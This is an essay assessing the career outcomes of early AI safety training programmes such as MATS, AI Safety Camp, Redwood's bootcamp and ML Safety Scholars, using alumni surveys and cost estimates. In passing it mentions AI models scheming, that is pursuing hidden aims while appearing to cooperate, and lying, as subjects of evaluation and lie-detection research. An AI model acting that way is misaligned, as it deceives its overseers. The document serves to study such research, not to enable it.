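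A more serious objection to the 5–10% forecast was that past results were a poor guide to the camp planned for 2023. It came from someone who had assessed the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for AI safety research. The assessor was happy with the fund's grants to past camps, but the 2023 camp depended more on its project leaders. The assessor found them markedly worse than in earlier years and was unexcited by almost all their proposals.

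Linsefors said the lower bar was deliberate. MATS took the best-known mentors and the strongest applicants, and the camp was for the many others who were still worth training, some of whom later got into MATS. This is a good argument for having such a camp, but it does not support Arb's 5–10% forecast, which was for a camp that ran as before. Camps 4 to 6 had between 22 and 45 participants each, and camp 9, in early 2024, had about 130. The camp survived, and in *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp Virtual*, the call for early 2026, it again asked project leads to propose the topics and choose their own teams.

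The camp's cost for each person it brought into the field also depends on this estimate. Assuming 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000, Arb put that cost at $6,000 to $60,000, with $12,000 to $30,000 as the middle of the range. The three online camps had been much cheaper, with recorded costs of about $24,000, or $3,000 for each of the eight, though this seems to leave out the organisers' pay.

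Even $30,000 is well below the $80,000 a year it cost to support an existing researcher through the Long-Term Future Fund, but a new researcher also needs a salary. If a university, government or company pays it, the safety funder pays only for the camp. A new researcher who applies to the same fund as everyone else competes for the same money. Arb wrote that producing more researchers would not advance the field if a lack of funding was holding it back, and that it did not know whether the field was shorter of researchers or money.

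## The first MATS fellowships and the organisations their alumni founded

Linsefors said MATS took the best-known mentors and the strongest applicants, so its early rounds should show how well the trainees of 2021 and 2022 could do at best. MATS fellows worked full time, received far more money than camp participants, and spent two months in Berkeley, near many of the people who might later hire or fund them.

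The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) recruited for the pilot in the winter of 2021–22 through recommendations instead of applications. As SERI explained that December, its staff asked discussion leaders on the Cambridge reading course to recommend promising participants, interviewed those participants, and paid the ones they chose for a six-week trial at ten hours a week. The trainees worked through Evan Hubinger's reading list, and each wrote a clearer and fuller version of an existing piece of research, usually a forum post. Hubinger used these write-ups to decide who would go on to two months of original research on a problem from his list. The organisers wanted "alignment theory", meaning reasoning about alignment from first principles instead of running experiments.

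The summer 2022 round was the first that anyone could apply to. Each mentor wrote selection questions, and applicants answered those of every mentor they wanted to work with. The organisers wrote in *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* that mentors had so little time that they would rather turn away a strong candidate than admit a weak one. They also believed that many potential researchers had the talent but lacked contacts, peers or savings, which a programme could supply.

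| Round | Fellows | Mentors |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2021–22 (pilot) | 14 at first, then about half that | 1 |
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 |
| Winter 2022–23 | 58 | 17 |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 |

Summer 2022 fellows got $6,000 for finishing the reading and the trial and another $16,000 at the end of the programme, plus housing and office space. For the following winter, SERI (2022) offered the same amounts, with money from the Long-Term Future Fund. That works out at about $8,000 a month in Berkeley. By summer 2023, when MATS was short of money, the stipend was $4,800 a month. In a later survey, 30% of alumni told MATS they would have come without a stipend.

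In summer 2022, mentors could let promising fellows stay on, and the winter round offered two-month extensions in Berkeley or London. Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) reported in *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* that 33 fellows from that summer applied for an extension and 25 got one. Kidd's reason for extensions was that two months was sometimes too short to tell who was truly promising. Extensions also gave fellows more time before they had to find a job.

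### Where the fellows went

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of all four rounds in the table. Seventy-two replied, a response rate of 46%, which is consistent with the 155 fellows MATS said it had supported by late 2023. About 35 of the 72 had jobs or internships in alignment or AI control, and about 21 were doing alignment research independently. Together, the two groups made up 78% of respondents.

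As with Arb's survey of the camp, the result depends heavily on the people who did not reply. The true figure would be 36% if none of those 83 people were doing safety research and 90% if all of them were. MATS also pooled the four rounds, so the survey has no separate rate for people who entered in 2021 and 2022. The 60 fellows from summer 2023 made up more than a third of the total.

The 21 independent researchers are relevant to the fear of a surplus, because someone who depends on short grants has not clearly found a place in the field. Thirty-nine per cent of respondents said job recommendations would help them. One wrote that they had been applying for safety positions "for years now", had tried living on short-term grants, and found it too stressful to continue. Another was a postdoctoral researcher on an unrelated topic who thought about alignment in their spare time. The first is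 very close to being stranded, despite having got through one of the most selective programmes in the field.

Other alumni took jobs. Just over half of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. One was about to pause a PhD to join Hubinger's team at Anthropic. By late 2023, according to MATS, its alumni had also gone to OpenAI, MIRI, the US government and research groups at Berkeley, New York University and MIT.

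One of the 72, or 1.4%, reported working on capabilities. MATS first published a figure of 7%, or five people, but corrected it because two of the five had not finished the programme in time to fall within the survey's scope and another two had replied after MATS collected the data. Leaving out the late replies was reasonable, because MATS had also left out late replies from other alumni, but MATS still knew of three people from these rounds who worked on capabilities. In May 2023 MATS had argued that it would do far more good than harm even if each round produced between one and five capabilities researchers, which it thought very unlikely. Three known cases in four rounds is below that range, though the number among people who didn't reply is unknown.

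MATS's 2026 recruiting page, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, has profiles of several of the early fellows.

Thomas Larsen took part in MATS in summer 2022 and again that winter. He worked at MIRI, left to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and is now a researcher at the AI Futures Project. He also helps the Long-Term Future Fund decide on grants, and by summer 2023 he was running a workshop to explain the fund's decisions to new MATS fellows. He went from trainee to grantmaker in about a year, which suggests the field had few experienced people.

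Johannes Treutlein, who worked with Hubinger in summer 2022, started a PhD at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. Since 2024 he has been at Anthropic, where he looks for weaknesses in the company's alignment methods.

Jay Bailey, another summer 2022 fellow, got a grant for a project with someone he had met at MATS. He later tested frontier models at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and MATS's page *Jay Bailey* now lists him at Arcadia Impact. The institute also hired a fellow from the next round, in winter 2022–23, according to MATS's page *Asa Cooper Strickland*.

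Dane Sherburn is harder to classify because MATS's *Dane Sherburn* lists OpenAI as his current employer but doesn't give his role, and OpenAI employs people to do both safety and capabilities work. He went through Redwood's bootcamp before MATS, where his mentor in autumn 2022 was William Saunders, a research engineer at OpenAI.

MATS chose which alumni to feature on its recruiting page, so the page is unlikely to include people who gave up. Their careers still show what kinds of job existed. Apart from OpenAI, most of the employers were public bodies, non-profits or a frontier lab's safety team. When the fellows started, several of these employers had hardly any jobs of this kind or did not yet exist.

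### Alumni who hired others

In May 2023, Kidd described three alumni-led groups as hiring: Leap Labs, Apollo Research and Vivek Hebbar's team at MIRI. If enough trainees go on to hire others, a programme can create some of the jobs its later trainees need.

Hebbar's team was the quickest to form. He went from MATS trainee to listed mentor for winter 2022–23 in less than a year, and was still mentoring in summer 2023. MIRI, an existing institute, funded the five hires that followed his arrival there. These hires show that a new research lead could open posts at MIRI, but not how long the posts lasted.

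Jessica Rumbelow, a 2022 fellow, founded Leap Labs. She and Matthew Watkins had found odd fragments of text, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", that made GPT models misbehave. MATS still listed Leap Labs among the companies its alumni had founded in its call for summer 2026 fellows, but such a list does not show how many people a company employs or whether it is hiring.

Apollo Research is the strongest example for Kidd's argument. Marius Hobbhahn founded it after working with Hubinger in the winter 2022–23 round. It tests AI models for scheming, or pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate, and works with several frontier labs. A 2026 job advertisement, *People Ops, Associate/Senior Associate (Expression of Interest)*, puts its staff at about 35, in London and the rest of Europe. An earlier advertisement, *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, named 11 people on the evaluations team. *Apollo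 Update May 2026* announced that Apollo had opened an office in San Francisco and was hiring for every technical role there and in London.

One fellow from a round of 58 founded Apollo, which now employs more than half as many people. Some of its staff would surely have found other safety jobs, and a donor who gives money to Apollo has less to give to other groups, so the number of jobs it added to the field is smaller than its headcount. Apollo is now building Watcher, a product that monitors coding agents. If companies pay for it, the resulting jobs won't use up money from safety donors.

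More jobs at Apollo Research also don't necessarily mean jobs for people who went through these programmes. In its 2026 hiring post, Apollo told applicants they did not need a formal background in AI safety. And most of the growth came too late for someone who finished a fellowship in early 2023 and needed a salary that spring.

Hobbhahn says that Apollo almost certainly would not have happened without MATS. He explains that founders have to know and trust each other, and that MATS let him watch other people's research and get to know them before any of them had to commit. I would normally discount a testimonial on a recruiting page, but he at least explains how the programme could have made the difference.

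 AI Safety Camp's organisers also count Apollo among their successes, so anyone adding up the programmes' achievements would count Apollo twice.

Jesse Hoogland, from the same winter round, founded Timaeus, which studies how the internal structure of AI models develops during training. He too calls MATS the turning point in his career. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd estimated that about 10% of all MATS alumni had founded something, but he claimed little credit for it. He gave a short talk each round and invited anyone interested to see him, and he expected most of the founders had wanted to start something anyway.

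An experienced mentor objected in the comments that founding a safety organisation is very hard and that people should generally work in the field first. When a reader asked whether anyone at Apollo had such experience at the start, Kidd named its chief operating officer, who joined soon after it began, but another reader pointed out that the officer did not seem to have worked in AI safety before. Apollo's success suggests that relatively new people can sometimes succeed, though one case doesn't show how often.

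### The 2025 alumni survey

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. The survey went to people from every round, but it provides very little information about the first ones. MATS published results by round only for rounds where it had application data. Those results cover 106 people and start at round 4.0, in summer 2023. At most 17 respondents can have come from the three earlier rounds, which had roughly 95 fellows.

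About four-fifths of the 106 respondents came from rounds 6.0 to 8.1, which began in summer 2024 or later. The 33 people from the 2025 round had barely finished the programme or were still on an extension, so their answers could not show where they would settle. MATS also warned that successful alumni were more likely to respond, and suggested treating the results as an upper limit on its impact.

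Some of the figures are hard to believe even as an upper limit. Among the 18 people in round 8.1, 94% supposedly worked at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier lab. The frontier-lab figure is at least 50% in every round, yet Kidd estimated later that year that only 22% of all alumni were doing safety work at for-profit companies of any kind. Either the column measures something other than where people worked, or it contains a mistake. MATS also wrote that alumni mentioned better skills less often than contacts or a stronger CV, but its own table shows 32 mentions of skills, 30 of a stronger CV and 24 of contacts.

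MATS's broader claims don't separate out the early rounds either. MATS says on its 2026 recruiting page that 75% of the 631 people who have taken part since 2021 work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Fellows from the first three rounds make up about 15% of that total, so the overall share could still be 75% even if all of them had left the field.

### From one in three to one in 23

Kidd put the acceptance rate at 33% in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. The summer 2022 cohort had 31 fellows, so a little over 90 people applied if nearly everyone offered a place accepted it. In summer 2023, 15% of the 461 applicants got in. In summer 2026, about 2,200 people applied for about 120 places, enough for roughly 5% of them.

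The fall is slightly smaller than it looks, because by 2025 the application had several stages and the 4.3% includes people who dropped out along the way. Among those who completed every stage, the rate was about 7%. That is the better comparison with 2022, when applicants had to answer the mentors' questions just to apply.

Between summer 2022 and summer 2026, the number of places grew about fourfold, while applications grew more than twentyfold. This does not show that MATS was turning away hundreds of people who could do the work. In summer 2023, one mentor accepted nobody because no applicant met their standards, while another accepted 31%. Rocket and colleagues nevertheless wrote that they could not accept every good candidate because mentors did not have time for them all.

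MATS accepted everyone who offered to mentor in summer 2022, but only 27% of those who offered for winter 2026, so the shortage of willing mentors that limited the first rounds had eased. Each extra place still needs funding, though, and Kidd noted that applications were growing much faster than the number of researchers working in the field.

### Did later fellows get worse?

MATS's acceptance rate has fallen, but its fellows may not have been getting better. When Kidd said in late 2025 that MATS had raised its standards every round, Oliver Habryka was astonished. He said it was "very very obvious" to him that the typical participant had been getting worse for several rounds. He claimed that by the end of the programme, half of the participants could not really explain why AI might threaten human survival. He said they might be better machine-learning researchers, but that they contributed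 less to the field than the early fellows had.

Kidd replied that mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on a standard coding test had all consistently risen, though he had no charts ready to publish. He thought Habryka was noticing a move from theory to experiments. From his own experience, he thought the claim about half the fellows was wrong. But he agreed that the average fellow now spent more time running experiments and less time reading about strategy than three years earlier, and he thought this was good.

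Habryka was not persuaded by the acceptance rate, because a programme that attracted people skilled at impressing its judges, as he feared MATS did, would also get more applicants every year. He found the mentors' ratings more interesting, but suspected they had risen because MATS had recruited more mentors who mainly wanted machine-learning skill. To rule this out, he would have needed ratings from the same mentors over time. Kidd said Habryka's explanation was basically correct, and that he saw the change as a strength.

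Kidd measured how well fellows carry out research, as judged by the people who supervise and hire them. Habryka cared about whether fellows understand the danger and can work out for themselves what is worth doing, and said he didn't much care about extra machine-learning skill. So fellows could easily have improved by Kidd's measure while declining by Habryka's.

Some evidence supports Habryka's view that fellows now arrive knowing less about AI safety. In 2022 the organisers wanted applicants who knew the field as well as someone who had completed the reading course. MATS's *Summer 2022* also carries the current advice to applicants, which is that they need no previous experience in AI safety. The change was under way by summer 2023, when about a quarter of fellows attended none of the four sessions of a follow-up reading course and only about 15% attended all of them. But many mentors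 had set their own reading, and some had told their fellows to give the course a low priority.

One person who was a fellow in both summer 2023 and summer 2025 guessed that quality had gone down slightly. They remembered more people in 2023 who had really impressed them, but also more who were "very incompetent". Some of the 2025 fellows seemed never to have thought about the risk of extinction, though most were very concerned about it. This contradicts Habryka's "half", but partly supports the rest of what he said. The former fellow also gave a good explanation, which was that the first rounds could draw on people who had cared about AI safety for years without having a programme to apply to, and after those people had taken part, later rounds had to recruit from a less committed pool.

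Some early fellows did experimental research, although the programme was named for theory. MATS's *Winter 2023* credits fellows from that round with contributions to several widely cited experimental papers. In one, researchers compared a language model's internal activity on contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and added the difference back in while the model was running, which shifted the tone of its output. Another described a way to detect lies by asking a model unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie and looking for a pattern in the answers. These papers show that some early fellows were very capable at experiments, but they don't show how the typical early fellow compared with later ones. Older papers have also had longer to collect citations.

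The former fellow suggested testing future participants, without internet access, on basic alignment questions such as why training by reward might lead a system to seek power. That would measure what Habryka cares about, but it comes too late for a fair comparison with 2022. If MATS has kept the written answers from its first open round, it could ask mentors to grade them alongside recent ones without telling them which year each answer came from.

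## Bootcamps, student courses and small fellowships of 2022

MATS later asked its alumni what they were doing, but most of the smaller programmes of 2022 left only a survey from their final week or an organiser's impressions from a few months later. Roughly 200 people took part in the four programmes below, assuming Redwood Research filled the places it planned.

### Redwood's bootcamp

In January 2022 Redwood and Lightcone ran the first round of MLAB, the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp, for 28 people in Berkeley. Redwood wanted strong programmers who knew about a year of university mathematics. Participants programmed in pairs for about eight hours a day, in addition to lectures and reading. Buck Shlegeris believed people learned much faster by building small things than by reading papers or trying to reproduce whole ones.

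In the first week, participants wrote an image-recognition network layer by layer and a simple version of part of PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks. In the second week, they rebuilt two language models, BERT and GPT-2, and tried techniques for studying how they work internally. The third week covered reinforcement learning (training a system by reward) and ways of splitting a large model across many processors. An optional fourth week was for projects and conversations with alignment researchers.

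Some participants were surprised by how little the main curriculum covered alignment. Shlegeris thought that alignment research on machine-learning systems took basically the same skills as understanding those systems in general. He also thought that the best curriculum for machine-learning work outside Redwood would not be very different from his own. Three weeks of practice at building and training neural networks is also useful for making AI more powerful, so the fear about capabilities is easy to understand. Redwood's main safeguard was to favour applicants who wanted to work on alignment or another effective altruist cause. This was sensible, but it only works if those people still want the same thing a few years later.

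The early hiring results were good. According to Redwood Research's *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley*, published that spring, several participants were already working full time on alignment. Redwood had hired three participants and three of the teaching assistants, and had made an offer to a fourth participant, who took a job outside alignment instead.

About two-thirds of the 28 participants were students who could not yet take a job. Redwood made offers to four of the other nine or ten. This is a very high rate, but Redwood had set up the bootcamp partly to find staff and had just watched these people program for weeks. The figure also covers only the first few months, and Redwood later shrank, so the jobs may not have lasted. The announcement came too early to show what the 18 or 19 students did after their degrees.

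Redwood planned for about 40 participants in the second round, from 15 August to 2 September, and expected half to be professionals. The round went ahead, but Redwood does not seem to have published how many people attended or where they went afterwards.

There is a little evidence of MLAB's later influence. By spring 2023, Redwood was the largest single source of staff for ARC Evals (now METR), a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Three employees and two people on trial had come that way. These five could include people who had only applied to Redwood, had worked there, or had attended a different Redwood programme, so fewer than five may have attended MLAB. Dane Sherburn, the MATS fellow now at OpenAI, also attended MLAB. ARENA, a later bootcamp for people who want to work in alignment, based its curriculum partly on MLAB's, which supports Kidd's point that other groups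 could copy this kind of training.

### ML Safety Scholars

That summer, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit research and field-building organisation, ran ML Safety Scholars (MLSS), a remote programme for undergraduates. Students took existing university courses in machine learning and deep learning, then a new one on safety by Dan Hendrycks, who leads CAIS. The programme was meant to take 30 to 40 hours a week for nine weeks, but it ran for ten. Students who finished got $4,500, or $4,000 if they skipped the final project.

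Thomas Woodside, who managed the programme, reported that it received more than 450 applications and admitted just over 100 students, of whom 63 graduated and 41 dropped out. Many students had ticked a box saying they had 30 to 40 hours a week free, but had assumed the number was exaggerated. Women's odds of dropping out were 5.5 times as high as men's, and women more often cited other commitments or personal, family or health reasons. Woodside regretted not following up more actively with students who were falling behind.

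He also suspected 19 students of plagiarism, and he expelled at least two students who appeared to have enrolled only for the money. Enrolling in a course that pays its students is weak evidence that someone wants to work in AI safety. But most graduates said they would not have taken part without the stipend.

Every graduate filled in the exit survey because CAIS would not pay them until they had. Forty-four of the 63 said the course had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said it had made them think it was less important. None of the 41 who dropped out took the survey. If none of them came to see AI safety as more important, then about 42% of everyone who started did, compared with 70% of those who finished.

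Woodside concluded from the career questions that many graduates were actively trying to work in AI safety and that the course had made them more confident in that choice. The course had also reduced some students' desire to do safety research, which he did not think was necessarily bad, since many had joined to find out whether the work suited them. One graduate wrote that they were "still fairly unsure" whether they were a good fit for technical research.

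These answers describe intentions, and the respondents were years away from needing a job. The course accepted students who had not yet started university. Someone who began a four-year degree in autumn 2022 would have finished in 2026, and a five-year PhD after that would last until 2031. A 19-year-old who has just been paid to spend a summer on AI safety may sincerely want to work on it and still end up doing something else.

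Woodside wrote that each graduate could be a great candidate for an entry-level safety job. But he said the real test would be what the students were doing later, and he planned to survey them again the following spring.

### What CAIS assumed about later careers

In July 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, which estimated how much research MLSS and similar programmes would produce. CAIS based the estimate on surveys of practitioners and its staff's judgement, and called its assumptions "first-pass guesses". The paper does not mention results from a follow-up survey.

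CAIS estimated how many quality-adjusted research years each programme would add, compared with what its participants would have done otherwise. One such year is a year's work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them).

| Programme | Cost | Research years added | Years per $1 million |
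|---|---|---|---|
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Funding a talented scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Funding a talented PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| MLSS | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship, for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

(The scientist's single year counts as 84 because CAIS assumed someone ten times as able as the average machine-learning researcher, working on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness.)

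CAIS imagined a student seriously pursuing technical safety work, perhaps getting into a top PhD programme, and then finding a position at a well-known research institution. It also expected some students to drift away from the most relevant topics after their PhDs. Its model weighted a professor ten times as much as a research scientist, and an engineer or a PhD student a tenth as much. An MLSS graduate who became an engineer on a safety team would therefore count for very little, and one who went into AI policy would count for nothing, because the model covered only technical research.

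CAIS seems to have expected few researchers from MLSS. Before adjusting for ability, topic or timing, the model's estimate for MLSS was 90 research years, over careers lasting 58 years. That is about what one and a half scientists would produce, or 15 engineers at the model's weights. This doesn't show how many graduates CAIS expected to find safety jobs, because one professor would have the same score as a hundred engineers.

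Most of the later fall in MLSS's score, from 340 research years to 6.4, comes from discounting future research. CAIS valued research done a year from now 20% less than research done today, because early work can shape a fast-growing field. A student with two years of university left, followed by a five-year PhD, would start as a scientist in seven years. A year of research would then be worth about a fifth as much as one today (0.8^7 ≈ 0.21), and even a 50-year career starting then would be worth slightly less than one year of research today. CAIS acknowledged that others would disagree, since some of the best safety work may have to wait for more advanced models.

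MLSS did badly compared with the other programmes mainly because CAIS assumed the course would make little difference to the topics its students later worked on. This is a surprisingly modest assumption for an organisation to make about its own course, and it may well be right. But CAIS also found that a programme's estimated benefit could differ a thousandfold between two plausible views about which research matters.

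One reader asked which inputs came from CAIS's own views and which came from evidence such as feedback surveys. The 6.4-year figure is a forecast based on guesses about what students would do, so it isn't evidence of what they did. By the time the estimate came out, CAIS had replaced MLSS with another course that it expected to be more cost-effective.

### Refine and its target of five new agendas

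Refine was much smaller, with five participants. Conjecture, an AI safety company, ran it in 2022 under Adam Shimi, one of Leong's interviewees. Shimi wanted people who would develop "radically different agendas" of their own rather than join existing lines of work.

A few weeks after the Refine programme ended, Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* gave it a score of nought out of five. Two participants were pursuing their own research ideas, though these were not radically different from established approaches. One was still developing an idea, another had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, and the fifth felt they needed more training before working directly on alignment.

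Four of the five participants might have met a looser standard, such as BlueDot's count of people working on AI safety. Neither score measures Refine's effect, because some participants had worked in alignment before they joined. All five told Shimi that Refine had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. He also expected most or all of them to contribute to the field, but he presented this as a hope, separate from the score.

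Shimi blamed the result partly on recruitment. He had advertised in effective altruist and rationalist circles, so he was unlikely to find people such as linguists or sociologists. He closed Refine to return to his own research, and noted that MATS was now training conceptual researchers well. A reader asked whether MATS or any similar programme had comparable statistics, and Shimi said he knew of none.

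### The first PIBBSS fellowship

The PIBBSS fellowship (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) paired 20 fellows with 14 alignment mentors for three months in summer 2022. The fellows came from other fields, such as philosophy, neuroscience, physics and evolutionary biology, and most had graduate-level research experience. Each received $3,000 a month.

PIBBSS judged that 11 to 15 of its 20 fellows had gained significant exposure to AI risk and alignment, and that the fellowship had made a significant difference to 12, because many had known little or nothing about the subject beforehand. The 12 are therefore not comparable with the eight people Arb credited to AI Safety Camp, who had gone on to publish on AI. Some PIBBSS fellows had changed research direction or taken jobs, but the organisers did not say how many. They said it was "largely too early to tell"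 whether people from such different fields would commit to alignment.

These fellows would be unusually informative to follow because a philosopher of science or a geneticist who takes up alignment has visibly changed course, while a computer science student might have been heading there anyway. They also had established careers to return to, so leaving alignment was less risky for them. Those careers already influenced some fellows during the summer, when academic incentives led them to aim for papers instead of quicker forum posts.

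Later accounts are not specific enough to show what happened to the first PIBBSS fellows. PIBBSS's *Retrospective* on the 2023 round named OpenAI, Anthropic, the research group Epoch and universities among the places alumni had gone, but did not say how many went to each or from which year. The organisers believed that the 2023 fellowship had moved more people into AI risk work than the first one. The 2023 fellows had about three more years of research experience on average, which may have helped.

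PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, offered the fellowship again for summer 2026 and listed similar destinations, plus the UK AI Security Institute. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* analyses more than 600 alumni profiles, including some from PIBBSS, and gives a preliminary figure of 80% still working in AI safety. That figure combines several fellowships, so the share among the 20 people from 2022 could be much higher or lower.

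### Tracing these cohorts now

Looking up all 200 or so people would be less work than BlueDot's search for 342 people. CAIS published a list of MLSS graduates, PIBBSS put its fellows' names on its website, and Refine's participants wrote about 25 public posts. MLAB's participants would be harder to find without Redwood's help. The 41 students who left MLSS would also be harder to find, and they are the most important people for a follow-up to include.

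A follow-up on these programmes would need to record more than current employers. For MLAB, it would need to separate participants from teaching assistants and record what people at frontier labs work on, because the bootcamp's skills are equally useful for safety and capabilities. For Refine, it would need to record what each person did before the programme and whether they were still pursuing the research idea they left with. For PIBBSS, it would need a category for academics who stayed in their own discipline but now spend part of their time on alignment.

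Following up on MLSS will take the most patience. Its exit survey was anonymous, so nobody can match a student's 2022 plans with their later career, and a follow-up would have to ask students to recall those plans. The follow-up should count people still in a degree or PhD separately, and ask everyone else whether they ever applied for safety jobs, for how long, and why they stopped. Without those answers, it would be unclear whether a graduate now writing software for a bank lost interest in 2023 or spent two years failing to get into the field.

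## Safety work, capabilities work or neither: the cohorts compared

Only three of the 2021–2022 programmes have a published record of what participants were doing more than a few months after finishing. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* covers the reading course, Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* covers the three online camps, and MATS surveyed alumni of its first four rounds in 2024.

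| Cohort | Number traced | Method and date | Definition of success | Share in safety | Share unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment course, 2022 | All 342 offered a place | Web search and survey, early 2024 | About full-time safety work | 36% | 64% (no published breakdown) |
| AI Safety Camp 4–6 | 101 | Search for publications, released January 2024 | First publication on AI or AI safety after the camp | Not measured; 21% passed the test | 34% had no written work on AI that Arb could find |
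| MATS, first four rounds | 72 of 155 | Survey, early to mid 2024 | Alignment job, internship or independent research | 78% of replies, 36% of all fellows | 54% |
| Redwood's first bootcamp | 28 | Organisers' report, spring 2022 | Full-time alignment work | "Several" people | Most |
| ML Safety Scholars | 63 of 104 | Exit survey, 2022 | None; students gave their plans | Not measured | All |
| Refine | 5 | Organiser's judgement, 2022 | A radically different research agenda | Not measured; none passed the test | Not reported |
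| PIBBSS, first round | 20 | Organisers' judgement, 2022 | Fellowship made a significant difference | Not measured; 12 passed the test | Not reported |

### Why the shares cannot be ranked

The reported shares working in safety, 78% for MATS and 36% for BlueDot's reading course, aren't directly comparable, because MATS divided by the number of people who answered its survey, while BlueDot divided by everyone it had offered a place. The 56 MATS alumni known to be in safety are also 36% of all 155 fellows. If those who didn't reply were half as likely to be in safety as those who did, the MATS share would be 57%.

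The definitions differ even more than the denominators. One blog post was enough to meet Arb's definition, while BlueDot's required roughly full-time work. BlueDot would count a Refine participant who left for a good job at an existing safety organisation as a success, but Adam Shimi would consider that a failure because he wanted new research agendas.

Even if every programme had used the same definition and traced everyone, the shares would still mostly reflect who got in. BlueDot accepted three-quarters of its applicants, while MATS accepted a third in summer 2022 and far fewer a year later. Laura Thomas-Walters makes this point about MATS in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*. She thinks the 30% of alumni who would have come without a stipend are the people most likely to have entered alignment research anyway, so MATS may be reporting the effect of its selection as the effect of its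 training.

Ryan Kidd didn't really dispute this. He replied that MATS deliberately picks the strongest applicants and tries to get them into safety careers as fast as possible, and that its main goal is not to be the only reason someone gets hired. That is a sensible aim, but selecting the strongest applicants makes a high placement rate weak evidence that the training works. He also said that the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but never published the results.

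Comparing programmes by the share of alumni in the field also gives every person equal weight. In the same discussion, someone who had rated hundreds of applicants for similar programmes guessed that the best three people in a group of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined. If so, a programme with a fifth of its alumni in the field could easily have done more good than one with four-fifths.

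### People who took several programmes

The counts also cannot be added together, because anyone who took both programmes appears in both. BlueDot found 123 people in safety work and MATS found 56, so the combined number of different people could be anywhere from 123 to 179. The overlap may well be large, because MATS expected its fellows to know the field as well as someone who had done the reading course.

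The summer course for undergraduates overlapped with the others too. According to the *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective*, 29% of the students had already completed the reading course or something similar, and 90% had some prior contact with effective altruism or AI safety.

People did not always move from easier programmes to harder ones. In the 2024 survey, one MATS alumnus was working on an interpretability project at AI Safety Camp, and another had gone on to learn more machine learning at the ARENA bootcamp. Kidd took the first reading course, applied unsuccessfully to two research institutes, joined the MATS pilot and ended up running MATS, so he fairly counts as a success for both the course and the fellowship.

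Totals can become implausible when organisations repeat them. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the number of BlueDot graduates in full-time AI safety roles at nearly 1,000 and the whole field at "over a thousand" people in 2025. Unless the field has grown enormously since then or the two figures use very different definitions, almost everyone in AI safety would have to be a BlueDot graduate. BlueDot's own figure of around 1,000 was for "high-impact" jobs of any kind.

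*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* has the best data on repeat training. Christopher Clay reviewed the LinkedIn profiles of 647 past and current participants in nine fellowships, including MATS, PIBBSS and several governance fellowships. He chose fellowships that could plausibly lead straight to a job. Even so, 139 people (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 did one afterwards, so 13 must have done both.

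The true share is probably higher. Clay thought people were much less likely to list junior programmes on LinkedIn, and anyone still on a fellowship had not yet had the chance to do another. About 20% of people from ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, went on to another fellowship, compared with about 7% from MATS. Nine people had moved directly between MATS and AI Safety Camp, in either direction, and seven between MATS and ARENA.

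More than a tenth of fellows went on to do another fellowship, which did not seem very efficient to Clay. One reader, who had found that about 10% of each MATS cohort had done MATS before, was less worried and compared it to students doing several internships. Another wondered how many people came back mainly for the money and would have been better off with a grant. Whether repeat fellowships support the fear of a surplus depends on why people do them. Someone changing specialism is doing fine, but someone who couldn't get hired may be close to stranded, and LinkedIn profiles would look the same in both cases.

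Clay's preliminary figure of 80% still working in AI safety came from a quick pass with AI tools and his own judgement of what counted. He thought his profiles covered between a third and a half of all alumni. If none of the others worked in safety, the share would be between 27% and 40%. That is surely too pessimistic, but one reader had a good reason to expect some bias in the 80% figure. Clay had found 218 of the 446 alumni that MATS claimed, and the reader suspected that people who leave the field tend to drop the fellowship from their profiles because a new employer would not recognise the name.

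The 80% figure also combines people who had just finished a fellowship with people who had finished years earlier. Clay listed retention after one, two and three years as something he could measure with his data, and those figures would be much more useful for judging the 2022 cohorts.

### What people say influenced them

Another approach is to ask people who already work in the field how they got there. In 2023 Coefficient Giving surveyed 329 people who worked on preventing global catastrophes, or seemed likely to. Asya Bergal, one of its grantmakers, described the results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). Respondents named, without a list to choose from, the four things that had most influenced their careers, and 60% named at least one programme or organisation that her team was funding. 80,000 Hours, which was itself the second most common answer in the survey,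 gives the figure as "over 60%" and cites it as evidence that field-building works.

Few people named the programmes of 2021 and 2022 in their answers. Seven named Redwood's MLAB bootcamp or its interpretability bootcamp, REMIX, six named MATS, and five named the online reading course, compared with 82 mentions for university groups and 66 for 80,000 Hours. AI Safety Camp is not among the common answers that Bergal published.

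I don't think these low numbers show that the programmes did little. Many participants had finished less than a year before the survey, and some were still students. University groups often taught the same material as the reading course. For example, Adam Kaufman, now a researcher at Redwood, joined an AI Safety Fundamentals reading group run by Harvard students, and he credits the Harvard group.

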